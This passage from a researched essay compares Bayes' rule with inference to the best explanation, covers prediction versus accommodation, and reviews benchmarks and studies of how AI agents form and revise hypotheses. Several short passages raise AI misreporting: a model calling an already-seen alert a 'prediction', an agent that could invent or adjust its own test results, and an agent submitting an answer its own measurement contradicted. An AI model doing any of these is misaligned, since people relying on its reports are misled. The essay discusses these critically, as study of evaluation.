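Bas van Fraassen sketched the bonus rule in 1989 in order to attack it, and Douven later made it precise and defended it. For a set of rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, the new probability of hypothesis Hi after evidence E is:

new P(Hi) = [P(Hi) × P(E | Hi) + f(Hi, E)] ÷ [the sum of the same quantity over all the hypotheses]

Here f(Hi, E) is a fixed bonus if Hi explains the evidence best and zero otherwise. Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. If f is zero for every hypothesis, the formula is Bayes' rule.

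Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.30 and 0.20, so Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. If we add a bonus of 0.1 to its 0.30 for being a good explanation, its probability rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67.

A fixed bonus has a larger effect when the evidence includes more detail, even if that detail is irrelevant. Suppose the evidence also includes the last digit of a ticket number, which had a 10% chance under either hypothesis. The likelihoods fall to 0.06 and 0.04. Bayes' rule still gives 0.60, because the ratio hasn't changed, but the bonus rule now gives 0.13 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.87. A model that applied this rule once to an incident report could become nearly certain of whichever explanation it ranked first, just because the report was long.

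Updating in small steps limits this effect, but then the result depends on the size of the steps. Douven has also studied rules that avoid it by making the bonus proportional to what Bayes' rule already gives. One uses a measure of explanatory power from Karl Popper:

power of H to explain E = [P(E | H) − P(E)] ÷ [P(E | H) + P(E)]

In the example, this score is about 0.09 for the first hypothesis and −0.11 for the second, with or without the ticket number. Adjusting each product by a quarter of its score gives the first hypothesis a probability of about 0.61.

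People seem to give good explanations some extra probability. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, describes an experiment he ran with Jonah Schupbach. They showed participants one urn with 30 black balls and 10 white, and another with 15 black and 25 white. An experimenter secretly chose an urn by tossing a coin and drew ten balls from it. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the draws so far and estimated the probability that the first urn was in use. The ratings helped predict the estimates even after Douven and Schupbach controlled for the correct probabilities. In a later analysis, participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate. This doesn't show that they would have been more accurate than someone who calculated the correct probabilities, which was possible in this task.

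### Van Fraassen's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, although the person taking them considers each one fair. Van Fraassen objected that anyone who follows the bonus rule is open to one. He took the argument from David Lewis. It works like this for the hypotheses above, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4:

1. Before the evidence arrives, Anna gives the first hypothesis a 60% probability on the condition that E occurs. She therefore thinks £60 a fair price for a bet that pays £100 if the hypothesis is true, with the money returned if E doesn't occur. She sells this bet to a bookmaker.
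2. She thinks that E has a 50% chance of occurring. She therefore pays £3.33 for a second bet, which returns £6.67 if E occurs.
3. If E doesn't occur, the first bet is off and she loses £3.33 on the second.
4. If E does occur, the bonus rule raises her probability to 66.7%. She now thinks £66.67 a fair price for the bet she sold for £60, and buys it back. This costs her £6.67 whether or not the hypothesis is true. She makes £3.33 on the second bet, so she is again down £3.33.

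The bookmaker only needs to know which rule Anna follows, not anything about the hypothesis. Lewis proved that such a set of bets exists for every rule that departs from Bayes' rule. Van Fraassen concluded that a probabilistic version of IBE is either redundant, because it agrees with Bayes' rule, or irrational.

Douven answers that accepting a predictable loss can be rational. People who eat in restaurants spend money they could have saved by cooking, but we don't consider them irrational, because they get a meal in return. Likewise, the benefits of the bonus rule might outweigh the risk of meeting such a bookmaker.

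He has also argued that its followers can avoid the loss, either by looking ahead and refusing the last bet or by choosing different priors, so that Bayes' rule produces the probabilities the bonus rule would have produced. Pettigrew objects that refusing the last bet conflicts with Anna's own probabilities, according to which the bet is worth accepting, and that choosing different priors distorts her beliefs about known chances. For the three-ball urn and a bonus of 0.1, she would have to believe that an urn with two violet balls out of three yields a violet ball 72% of the time.

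Pettigrew nonetheless agrees that the Dutch book is a weak argument by itself. It shows that the rule does very badly in one contrived situation, which few people will ever face. Researchers can use simulations to study whether the rule does better in other situations.

### Simulated coins, patients and markets

Douven simulated a coin whose chance of landing heads was 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each bias, he ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses. Two reasoners started with equal priors for all 11 biases. One used Bayes' rule, while the other added a bonus of 0.05 to the bias closest to the frequency of heads so far. Douven recorded when each first gave the true bias a probability above 0.9.

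The reasoner with the bonus usually reached that point sooner than the Bayesian. For biases from 0.1 to 0.5, it most often did so around the 100th toss, while the Bayesian's most common time was mostly well after that. When the coin always landed heads, the reasoner with the bonus was nine tosses faster.

The extra speed comes with the risk of giving the bonus to a false hypothesis. With a fair coin, this happens after ten tosses if the number of heads isn't exactly five, which has a 75% chance. Douven measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a reasoner's probabilities and the truth, counting the true hypothesis as 1 and the others as 0, so lower scores are better. The bonus made the average score slightly worse for most coin biases, though the differences were not statistically significant.

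To find out whether speed can make up for some loss of accuracy, Douven simulated an intensive care unit. Each patient had an unknown condition with 11 possible values, and test results came in one at a time. The risk of death rose while the doctor waited. The right treatment lowered it and a wrong one raised it. Doctors treated a patient as soon as the probability they gave one hypothesis passed 0.9. Of 200 doctors, 50 used Bayes' rule and 50 used the fixed bonus. The other 100 used proportional bonuses based on Popper's measure or a similar one by I. J. Good. After each doctor had treated 100 patients, Douven kept the better half and copied each of them once. Douven repeated this for 100 generations and ran the whole simulation 100 times.

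The Bayesians always died out. Doctors with the fixed bonus made up most of the final generations, with an average survival rate of 87.3%, compared with 87.2% and 87.1% for the two proportional rules.

These results support a bonus only after selection has tuned it. The fixed bonuses started at random values up to 0.25, and the doctors who used them did much worse than the Bayesians at first. The doctors who survived selection had bonuses of about 0.01. When Douven changed how the risk of death rose over time, Popper's rule came out ahead instead. An evaluator who adds probability for a good explanation has no such tuning to rely on.

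The fixed threshold also puts the Bayesians at a disadvantage. A Bayesian would ordinarily weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of a wrong treatment, and would sometimes act at a probability of 0.7. If she knew the odds built into the simulation and decided when to act this way, no other rule could do better on average.

#### Uncertain evidence

In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, Trpin and Pellert repeated the coin experiment in dim light, so the reasoners couldn't be sure how the coin had landed. One reasoner used Jeffrey conditionalization, the standard extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. It calculates each hypothesis's probability given heads and given tails, then averages the two, weighted by the reasoner's confidence in each outcome. The other reasoner used the same method with a bonus of 0.1. Trpin and Pellert ran 1,000 simulations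 for each of the 11 biases at each of five lighting levels, 55,000 in all, with up to 1,500 tosses per simulation. The table shows where the reasoners first gave some hypothesis a probability above 0.95.

| Result | Jeffrey conditionalization | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | 16% | 49% |
| False hypothesis | 24% | 30% |
| No hypothesis | 60% | 20% |

After 1,000 tosses, the average Brier score was 0.02 with the bonus and 1.06 without it. Much of the bonus rule's advantage probably comes from how the simulation treats the dim light. A reasoner who is "80% certain" of heads should be wrong about a fifth of the time, but the simulated reasoners always leaned towards the side on which the coin had landed. Their leanings were therefore a perfect record of the tosses, and the bonus went to the bias that best matched that record. Jeffrey conditionalization instead took the 80%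 at face value, so it treated a coin that always landed heads like one that did so 80% of the time.

In a second experiment, the reasoners started out knowing that the coin came from a set of 100, of which 50 were fair and another 42 nearly so. Over 500,000 simulations, the reasoner with the bonus first became highly confident of a false hypothesis in 47% of cases, compared with 3% for the one without. The reasoner with the bonus was still more accurate in the long run, with an average Brier score of 0.005 after 1,000 tosses against 0.356. But after 100 tosses it was less accurate, with a score of 0.54 against 0.48. Trpin and Pellert advise against the bonus rule when there is little evidence. An incident team with one outage and a few logs usually has little evidence.

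#### Asset prices

De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, used a more realistic problem. In a well-known stock market model, traders switch between four strategies. The task was to infer how strongly one of these strategies follows trends and how biased it is. Each of these two unknowns had 17 possible values, which gave 289 hypotheses, all with equal priors. De Pretis and colleagues simulated 10,000 price histories for each hypothesis to estimate how probable it made different outcomes. They then compared Bayes' rule with several rules that reward every hypothesis according to how well it explains the data. Two market settings, five choices of the true hypothesis and two measures of accuracy gave 20 comparisons.

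One explanatory rule was the most accurate in 15 of these, and Bayes' rule in three. The explanatory rule scores each hypothesis by P(E | H) × P(H | E). When the priors are equal, a hypothesis's new probability is proportional to the square of its likelihood. If two hypotheses have likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, the first gets a probability of 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Someone who used Bayes' rule but mistakenly counted the evidence twice would get the same answer.

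Counting evidence twice can help if the evidence is unusually good. For each true hypothesis, De Pretis and colleagues used the single outcome it made most probable instead of drawing evidence at random. This favors a rule that gives the evidence extra weight, which would look worse if some of the evidence were misleading. The gains were also often small, and in four of the five cases in each setting, every rule gave its highest probability to a false hypothesis. De Pretis and colleagues warn against sweeping claims for either side.

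### Why Bayes' rule can be less accurate most of the time and still be better

Pettigrew replies to the simulations with theorems about accuracy. They cover the Brier score and any other measure by which you expect your own probabilities, whatever they are, to be more accurate than any alternative. One theorem shows that whatever your priors are, they lead you to expect the greatest accuracy from Bayes' rule. Another shows that if you plan to use a different rule, some other prior combined with Bayes' rule would give you greater total accuracy whatever the truth is. No alternative has that advantage over a prior combined with Bayes' rule.

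Douven found in further simulations that the bonus rule was more accurate than Bayes' rule in most runs. That seems to contradict this, but the two-hypothesis example shows how both can be true. After E, the first hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true.

| | Brier score, Bayes' rule (0.60) | Brier score, bonus rule (0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis true (60% of cases) | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Second hypothesis true (40% of cases) | 0.72 | 0.89 |
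| Average | 0.480 | 0.489 |

The bonus improves accuracy in three cases out of five, but reduces it in the other two by more than the total gain. Pettigrew compares this to a drug that a doctor shouldn't prescribe even though it helps most patients, because its three equally likely results are a very small improvement, a small improvement, and terrible harm.

Pettigrew also questions whether reaching 0.9 quickly is worth anything. A rule for an urn of ten balls could leave every probability unchanged until the tenth draw, then assign certainty to the urn containing exactly the colours drawn. If it ever reaches the truth, it does so on the tenth draw, so it beats both Bayes' rule and the bonus rule on Douven's measure of speed. But it is a terrible rule, because it is often wrong and never revises its answer.

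Douven objects that the accuracy argument covers only the next update and evaluates it with probabilities the reasoner is about to give up. Pettigrew's versions of the theorems answer the first part, since they cover a whole series of updates and allow earlier or later ones to count more. The second part is stronger. If your priors are bad, your expectations about accuracy are bad too, and a bonus might happen to correct them. But then the remedy is to improve the priors, which is how Lipton and Weisberg wanted to use explanation. Pettigrew similarly concludes that IBE has plenty of room within Bayes' rule but shouldn't add probability beyond what the rule gives.

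### When the answer depends on how the list is drawn up

Climenhaga argues instead that IBE is incoherent. As *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* summarizes the argument, the hypothesis that best explains the evidence at one level of description can contradict the one that best explains it at another. Someone who believed the best explanation at each level would hold contradictory beliefs.

In a hypothetical outage, four possible causes are equally probable before we see the evidence, and one explanation is better than another if it makes the evidence more probable.

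| Cause | Type | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Network switch | Hardware | 0.9 |
| Power supply | Hardware | 0.1 |
| Program bug | Software | 0.6 |
| Configuration error | Software | 0.6 |

Among the four causes, the switch explains the evidence best. But "hardware" as a whole has a likelihood of 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1, while "software" has 0.6. So the best specific explanation is a hardware fault, even though a software fault is the best general explanation.

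Under the bonus rule, this leads to inconsistent probabilities. With a bonus of 0.1, an engineer who considers the four causes gives the switch a probability of 50%. If she considers only the two types, she gives hardware 38%. A switch is hardware, so it can't be more probable than hardware. Bayes' rule gives 41% for the switch and 45% for hardware, whichever list she uses.

A defender of bonuses could avoid the contradiction by using only one of the two lists, but someone would have to say which list is right, and Weisberg's proposal ran into much the same difficulty. With AI explanations, the list often depends on how the model happened to phrase its answer, so a bonus could change the ranking just because the model split one fault into two.

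### Reading a probability that a model reports

A report might read "switch failure, 60%, because one fault accounts for all five alerts". The model may have already used that reason to arrive at 60%. If so, a reader who easily takes the reason as further support, and goes above 60% because the explanation is neat, counts its neatness twice.

Lombrozo's students gave simpler explanations an unjustified fourfold increase in prior odds. A reader who did the same with this report would multiply odds of 60 to 40 by four, raising the probability from 60% to about 86%.

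To avoid this, the reader can ask the system for its priors and likelihoods, and where they came from. If the prior is a count of similar incidents, Roche and Sober's argument applies, and a convincing mechanism adds nothing to that prior. If the prior reflects a judgement that single faults are more common than multiple ones, it already accounts for simplicity. A reader who disagrees with that judgement should change the prior and recalculate. Suppose the system gave a switch failure and its only rival equal priors, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, but incident records show that switch failures are twice as common as the rival cause. The priors should then be 2/3 and 1/3, which raises the probability of a switch failure from 60% to 75%. The increase is legitimate because it comes from the records.

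Some systems report only a final percentage, or give priors afterward that they didn't use to reach it. The reader then can't tell whether the percentage already reflects how good the explanation is, and so has no basis for raising it on those grounds. But an engineer who finds an entry in the switch's log that wasn't in the model's input has new evidence, and can update on it in the usual way.

A bonus would also be risky when the list of causes may be incomplete. In the earlier example with a catch-all hypothesis, the switch had a 33% probability if unlisted causes would account for the evidence as well as the switch did. The catch-all is too vague to earn a bonus for explanation, so only the switch would get one. A bonus of 0.1 would raise the switch's probability to 41%, even though the evidence had not made unlisted causes less likely.

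## Testing a posited cause on evidence it was not built to fit

A second advantage of the engineer's new log entry is that the model had never seen it, so the model could not have shaped its explanation to fit the entry. How much credit an AI system deserves for an explanation that fits every fact in its prompt depends partly on whether evidence counts for more when nobody built the hypothesis to fit it.

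*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A hypothesis that fits some data accommodates them if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts them if nobody did. A theory can therefore predict something that everyone already knew. Philosophers usually say that general relativity predicted the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because Einstein apparently didn't use the anomaly to construct the theory.

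### The case for prediction

William Whewell argued in the 1840s that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it couldn't have done so by luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". Mill was in the minority. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Duhem among those who gave extra weight to evidence discovered after the theory.

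Maher supported this view with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses that show no pattern, writes down the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The predictions for the last toss and the evidence from the first 99 are the same in both cases, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if you had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the second person had a reliable method, you should now be practically certain of it. The first person has shown no sign of a method, so the chance that their prediction of heads is right is still 50%.

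Marc Lange pointed out that the difference disappears if the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, because anyone can then see the pattern that connects the first 99 results to the next one. So a successful prediction is most informative when you can't tell from the hypothesis itself whether its parts belong together.

Peter Lipton worried that a theorist who already knows a result may fudge the theory to fit it, perhaps without noticing, whereas one who doesn't know the result has no reason to. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston proposed that it had negative weight. This saved the theory but clashed with everything else they believed about matter. Other scientists could look for signs of fudging in the theory itself, but they judge this imperfectly, so it helps them to know whether the theorist had the data.

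Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the danger of building a theory to fit known data is overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie builds her theory on all of it, while Penny builds hers on the first part and then predicts the rest accurately. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit the first part, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

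Searching through many possible causes creates a similar problem. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant training practices, such as weaning, with later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some were likely to correlate by chance. Suppose a model compares an outage with 200 unrelated measurements, each of which has a 5% chance of appearing connected by accident. About ten will, and the model can write a convincing story about any of them. But if it has to choose one and test it on the next outage, an unrelated measurement has only a 5% chance of appearing connected again.

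### The case that only content matters

John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and he thought this reason provides the extra support. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

Data can support a hypothesis that someone built to fit them. The most extreme opposing view is that they never can, which Colin Howson refuted with an urn of black and white tickets. You draw a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and find that 30% are black. You then propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though you built it from them. Mayo gives a simpler example. If you average a class's test scores and propose that the result is the class's average,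 your hypothesis had to fit the scores, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false.

John Worrall explains when such fitting is harmless. A theory often has a general core and some adjustable parameters. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, and the wavelength of sodium's yellow light is an adjustable parameter. Scientists can calculate that wavelength from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support a specific version of the theory, but only if there is independent reason to accept that light is a wave. Worrall's test is whether fixing a parameter of the theory required the data, regardless of what the theory's author did.

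Suppose an AI model blames "a network fault that began at 14:05 and affected racks 3 and 12", having taken the time and racks from the alerts. The alerts support those details if there was a network fault, but they may do little to show that there was one. If the explanation also implies that a machine in rack 12 lost its connection at 14:05, and it was written without that machine's log, we can use the log to test whether the fault occurred.

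The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Most defenders of prediction now hold that it matters only as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory that hasn't overfitted. Hitchcock and Sober agree that an evaluator who can calculate both theories' expected accuracy, using the formula that penalizes extra parameters, has no more reason to ask how the theories were built. Nobody can do that calculation for an explanation in ordinary prose, so it still matters how the explanation was built.

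### When a model can explain anything

Karl Popper complained that Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could explain any event. A language model can do the same on any subject. It can attribute an outage to the switch and, once an engineer reports that the switch is fine, attribute it to the database within seconds. The second explanation may read as though the evidence had pointed to the database all along.

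In his defence of prediction, Roger White argues that if a theorist chose a theory because it fits the data, the fit is no evidence that the theorist is good at finding the truth. Likewise, if a model would have produced a fitting explanation for any logs, the fact that it found one is no evidence that it is reliable. The logs may still support the explanation, but an evaluator has to assess that support directly.

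It is also harder to know what evidence a model used. A scientist can usually say which results she had seen, but a model's training data may have included accounts of the case. Researchers who want a real prediction therefore need data that did not exist when the model was trained, or data they have disguised.

*State of the field* considers a scientist who passes off an accommodation as a prediction. A natural criticism is that she claims more support than she has. A model does the same if it has read all the alerts and then writes that its explanation "predicts" the alert at 14:20. That claim counts as a fabrication under the definition used here.

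Dellsén argues that accommodation has one advantage, which is that if the data came before the hypothesis, nobody can have invented or adjusted them to support it. Data collected later lack this protection. His concern is human fraud, but an AI agent that proposes a cause and then runs its own tests could also invent or adjust the results. The best test data are therefore those the agent neither saw beforehand nor produced itself.

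### MechHypoBench

Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, applied this idea to 300 tasks. Their benchmark, MechHypoBench, tests whether AI agents can work out the mechanism behind a set of observations. Real datasets rarely come with a known mechanism, so the researchers combined real conditions with calculated outcomes:

1. They took mechanisms from 244 published papers in 14 scientific fields and turned each into equations. These relate an outcome to four kinds of factor: the one under study, the surrounding context, past exposure, and the stage of the process. In a chemistry task, these are the concentration of a reactant, the state of a catalyst's surface, the catalyst's earlier treatment, and the stage of the reaction.
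2. They paired the mechanisms with 150 datasets that other scientists had collected independently. The datasets supplied the conditions, with all their natural gaps and groupings. The mechanism then calculated the outcome under each set of conditions, and the researchers added noise.
3. They replaced the field's own terms with neutral labels, so that an agent couldn't simply recall the paper.
4. They gave the agent part of the data and asked it to explain, in its own words, how the outcomes arise.
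5. They tested the explanation on withheld comparisons. Each one pairs two sets of conditions that differ in a single factor, and the question is whether the outcome rises, falls or stays the same.

In 120 easy tasks, a simple model that treats each factor separately gets at most three of ten comparisons wrong. In 180 hard tasks it gets at least six wrong, because the effect of one factor depends on the others.

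The agent doesn't answer the comparisons itself, since it might rely on patterns it had noticed but left out of its explanation. Instead, a separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only the hypothesis and the comparisons. It gives a probability for each of the three possible answers, which allows it to express doubt when the hypothesis is vague. Xie and colleagues then calculate two scores:

- agreement = comparisons where the most probable answer is right ÷ all comparisons
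- penalty = the average of −log(probability given to the right answer)

Confident errors receive a large penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the right answer had a probability of 50% and 2.30 if it had 10%. Giving each of the three answers a probability of one third would yield a penalty of 1.10.

To find out what these scores mean, the researchers also gave the interpreter the true mechanism, once with its equations and once in words only. As controls, they gave it a hypothesis that didn't belong to the task, or none. The table shows the results for agents without extra instructions. Codex and Claude Code are the programs that let a model run code and use files.

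| Hypothesis from | Agreement, easy | Agreement, hard | Penalty, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.13 |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 64.6% | 49.3% | 1.39 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 59.2% | 43.8% | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code | 49.2% | 34.0% | 2.03 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 45.7% | 28.7% | 2.07 |
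| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 43.7% | 28.8% | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex | 41.4% | 31.2% | 2.16 |
| GLM-5.2 in Codex | 40.9% | 28.7% | 2.05 |
| AutoDiscovery (40 tasks only) | 27.5% | 27.1% | 1.53 |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% | 3.15 |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% | 2.00 |

The fairest comparison is with a written description of the true mechanism, since the agents also wrote their hypotheses in words. The best agent scored 23 points lower than that description on easy tasks and 34 points lower on hard ones. On the hard tasks, every agent's penalty was above 1.10, so the interpreter would have done better by ignoring the hypotheses and assigning each answer a probability of one third.

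More surprisingly, most agents did worse on the hard tasks than a mismatched hypothesis. A mismatched hypothesis probably beats no hypothesis because it at least implies that something changes, and "no change" is seldom the right answer. Missing answers account for part of the agents' deficit. The general agents delivered valid output on 214 to 289 of the 300 tasks, and the researchers scored each missing answer as if the agent had offered no hypothesis. Suppose an agent that scored 29% had missed 86 tasks, spread evenly over both difficulty levels. It would have scored about 34% on the hard tasks it finished, still below the 40% for a mismatched hypothesis.

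Two of the systems, AI-Scientist-v2 and AutoDiscovery, were designed for scientific discovery. Both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and did worse than the same model in an ordinary coding program. Giving agents written guidance on scientific methods made little consistent difference.

In a further experiment on 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave two agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions. The agents could have calculated everything in the summaries from their own data, but the summaries still raised agreement by 10 points for both. Telling the agents to keep careful records of their findings raised it by only about 2 points. The agents had apparently overlooked useful patterns because they hadn't looked for them, so better notes didn't help much. Even with the summaries, their agreement remained well below that of the true mechanisms.

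### Different mechanisms with the same predictions

MechHypoBench does on a large scale what Eulig's regime-shift check does for a single claim, and neither can distinguish between hypotheses that imply the same results for the test cases. For example, a catalyst may slow down because molecules gradually block the sites where the reaction takes place, or because its particles clump together and leave fewer sites exposed. Both hypotheses imply a slower reaction after long use, so both will get full marks if the withheld comparisons vary only how long the catalyst has been in use. A chemist could tell them apart by cleaning the catalyst, which should restore it if the sites were blocked but not if the particles had clumped.

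Using only directions makes such ties more likely, because a mechanism that doubles the outcome and one that raises it by 1% predict the same direction. An agent could even do well without proposing a mechanism, by listing rules such as "the outcome rises with the first factor early in the process and falls with it later". Del Giudice (2024) calls the corresponding mistake in machine learning the Prediction-Explanation Fallacy. Researchers often deliberately make predictive models unrealistic to help avoid overfitting, so a model's success doesn't show that the world works as the model does.

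A comparison that changes one factor at a time can still expose errors that a test on more data of the same kind would miss, provided it changes the right factor. In the earlier example of the two services, more ordinary records could not refute the false claim that A's failures bring down B, but switching A off could.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the hypothesis may be wrong, or it may be correct but too vague for the interpreter to derive an answer. Vagueness is presumably why the true mechanisms scored lower when described in words than with equations. A high score shows that a hypothesis behaves like the true mechanism under the tested conditions.

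### Revising a hypothesis as evidence arrives

In practice, evidence rarely arrives all at once. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 existing datasets, and in six the model received evidence in stages.

In one of the six, the model has to name the group responsible for a series of cyberattacks. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the group's motives, techniques and past attacks, and the model receives about four at a time. It names a group after each batch and can see all its earlier answers. Eight models each worked through 50 cases, for a total of 400 episodes.

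The model's first answer was right in only about 74 of the 400 episodes, yet in 78.5% of episodes it named the same group every time. Of the roughly 326 episodes that began with a wrong answer, seven (about 2%) ended with the right one. Two other episodes went from right to wrong. Changing answers more often didn't help in itself, since the smallest model changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never found the right group.

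Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. The results fit that conclusion, but would look much the same if the models couldn't recognize the group from any amount of this evidence. Separating the two possibilities would require giving the same models all the evidence at once. If they then did much better, the early answer would be the cause. The study also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum, and ran each case only once.

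In the other five datasets, four on medical diagnosis and one on cloud failures, the model chooses what to ask or measure next. A judge model, given the answer, decided whether each step was relevant to it. The share of relevant steps fell from 52% at the start to 25% late in the episode for Gemini-3.8-Flash, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of this decline is a selection effect, because easy cases end early and leave only the hard ones. The judge may also have undervalued questions that rule out a rival diagnosis, since these aren't directly about the right one.

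Only 35% of episodes began with a relevant question, but the model reached the right answer in 39.7% of those, compared with 16.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that a relevant first question causes a correct diagnosis, because a model that already gives the right disease a high probability will ask about it and will also tend to name it.

#### Written reasoning and accuracy

Salimi and colleagues also compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helped when the explanation depended on a chain of given facts. On one set of logic problems, it raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 13% to 68%. But written reasoning often hurt when the model had to propose an open-ended hypothesis. On a task that asked for mechanisms in materials science, it lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 77% to 65%.

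GPT-5.6-Luna was less accurate when it wrote eight reasoning steps than when it wrote a few. On short questions, it was right 78.5% of the time with two steps and 53.1% with eight. On long questions, it was right 27.5% of the time without written reasoning, 85.8% with three or four steps and 33.3% with eight. Models probably write more when a problem is hard, so limiting the number of steps wouldn't necessarily help. But readers shouldn't take a long justification as a sign that the answer is right.

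Readers also shouldn't rely on the style of the reasoning. In three of the larger models, right and wrong answers were almost equally likely to follow reasoning that moved from evidence to hypothesis. The reasoning behind right answers covered somewhat more of the facts in the question, 72% compared with 61% for wrong answers. Across all eight models, the reasoning behind wrong answers more often contained unresolved contradictions, which tended to appear from the first few steps. An evaluator can check for missed facts and unresolved contradictions without knowing the right answer.

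### How often agents ignore evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle evidence they gathered themselves. They ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required finding something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit.

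Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in 626 records of agents at work as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement and so on. It then linked the steps, for example connecting a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. Patterns in these links served as the measures of good and bad reasoning.

| Pattern found in the record | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
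| Gathers evidence but doesn't use it | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| States a hypothesis but never tests it | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revises a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Leaves a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Overall, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26%. One agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but guessed without looking at it. Another agent proposed a molecule that implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms, noted that the measurement showed three, and submitted the molecule anyway.

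The 68% is the share of records in which the pattern occurs, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent overlooks one result in ten at random, a record with three results has a 27% chance of containing the pattern, and one with ten has a 65% chance. This may explain why Claude, which performed best on the tasks and tended to make the most measurements, looks worst on this measure. The rate was also higher in procedural tasks (82%), where ignoring a routine output often does no harm, than in tasks that required forming hypotheses (60%).

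The labelling may also inflate the figure. A piece of evidence counts as "ignored" if the labelling model drew no link from it to anything later, and the model was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. Three experts checked 25 of the records and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they apparently judged the labels they were shown, so their agreement is weaker evidence about missing links.

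Similar care is necessary in interpreting the 26%, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are better evidence of a fault, because the agent had a reason to change its mind and did nothing about it. They appeared in 8% to 24% of the records, depending on the model. It is also hard to say how unusual any of these rates are without records of human scientists doing the same tasks.

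All three models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers attribute the patterns to the models because changing the program around them made little difference. Replaying the first steps of a successful run didn't help on the harder tasks either, until agents had received nearly the whole solution.

### The hypothesis and its author

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the process such an agent uses to produce a result can't justify that result. That is fair, but an independent test can still justify it, as rerunning the generator did for the elliptic-curve seeds. A withheld comparison tests the particular hypothesis, whereas how often an agent ignores evidence or changes its mind is a measure of the agent.

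The MechHypoBench figures give a rough idea of how these two kinds of information combine. Suppose a correct hypothesis gets 83% of hard comparisons right, like the true mechanisms described in words, and a false one gets 40%, like the mismatched hypotheses. If the comparisons are independent, a correct hypothesis is about 200 times as likely as a false one to get nine out of ten right. Even if only one in 50 of the agent's hypotheses is correct, one that gets nine right has about an 80% chance of being correct. If nine in ten of an agent's hypotheses are correct but its latest gets only five of ten comparisons right, the chance that the latest is correct falls from 90% to about 39%.

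This calculation assumes that the false alternatives behave like mismatched hypotheses. If a rival explanation, such as clumped particles instead of blocked sites, implies the same ten answers, the test cannot distinguish the two, and the evaluator must go back to comparing their priors.

An agent's track record matters most when no further test is possible, as with an outage that is over and has left no other logs. It can also guide how people use the agent. If the agent rarely abandons its first explanation, an engineer can give all the evidence to a fresh copy that hasn't seen that explanation. If the copy names a different cause, the original agent may have kept its explanation only because it came first.

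## A standard for evaluators, with a worked case

An engineer can't run every check on an AI explanation during an outage, so she needs to know which checks matter most and what she can tell other people based on each result. Logicians, intelligence agencies and developers of AI scientist systems have written checklists that help, but each has gaps when the explanation comes from a language model.

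### Existing checklists

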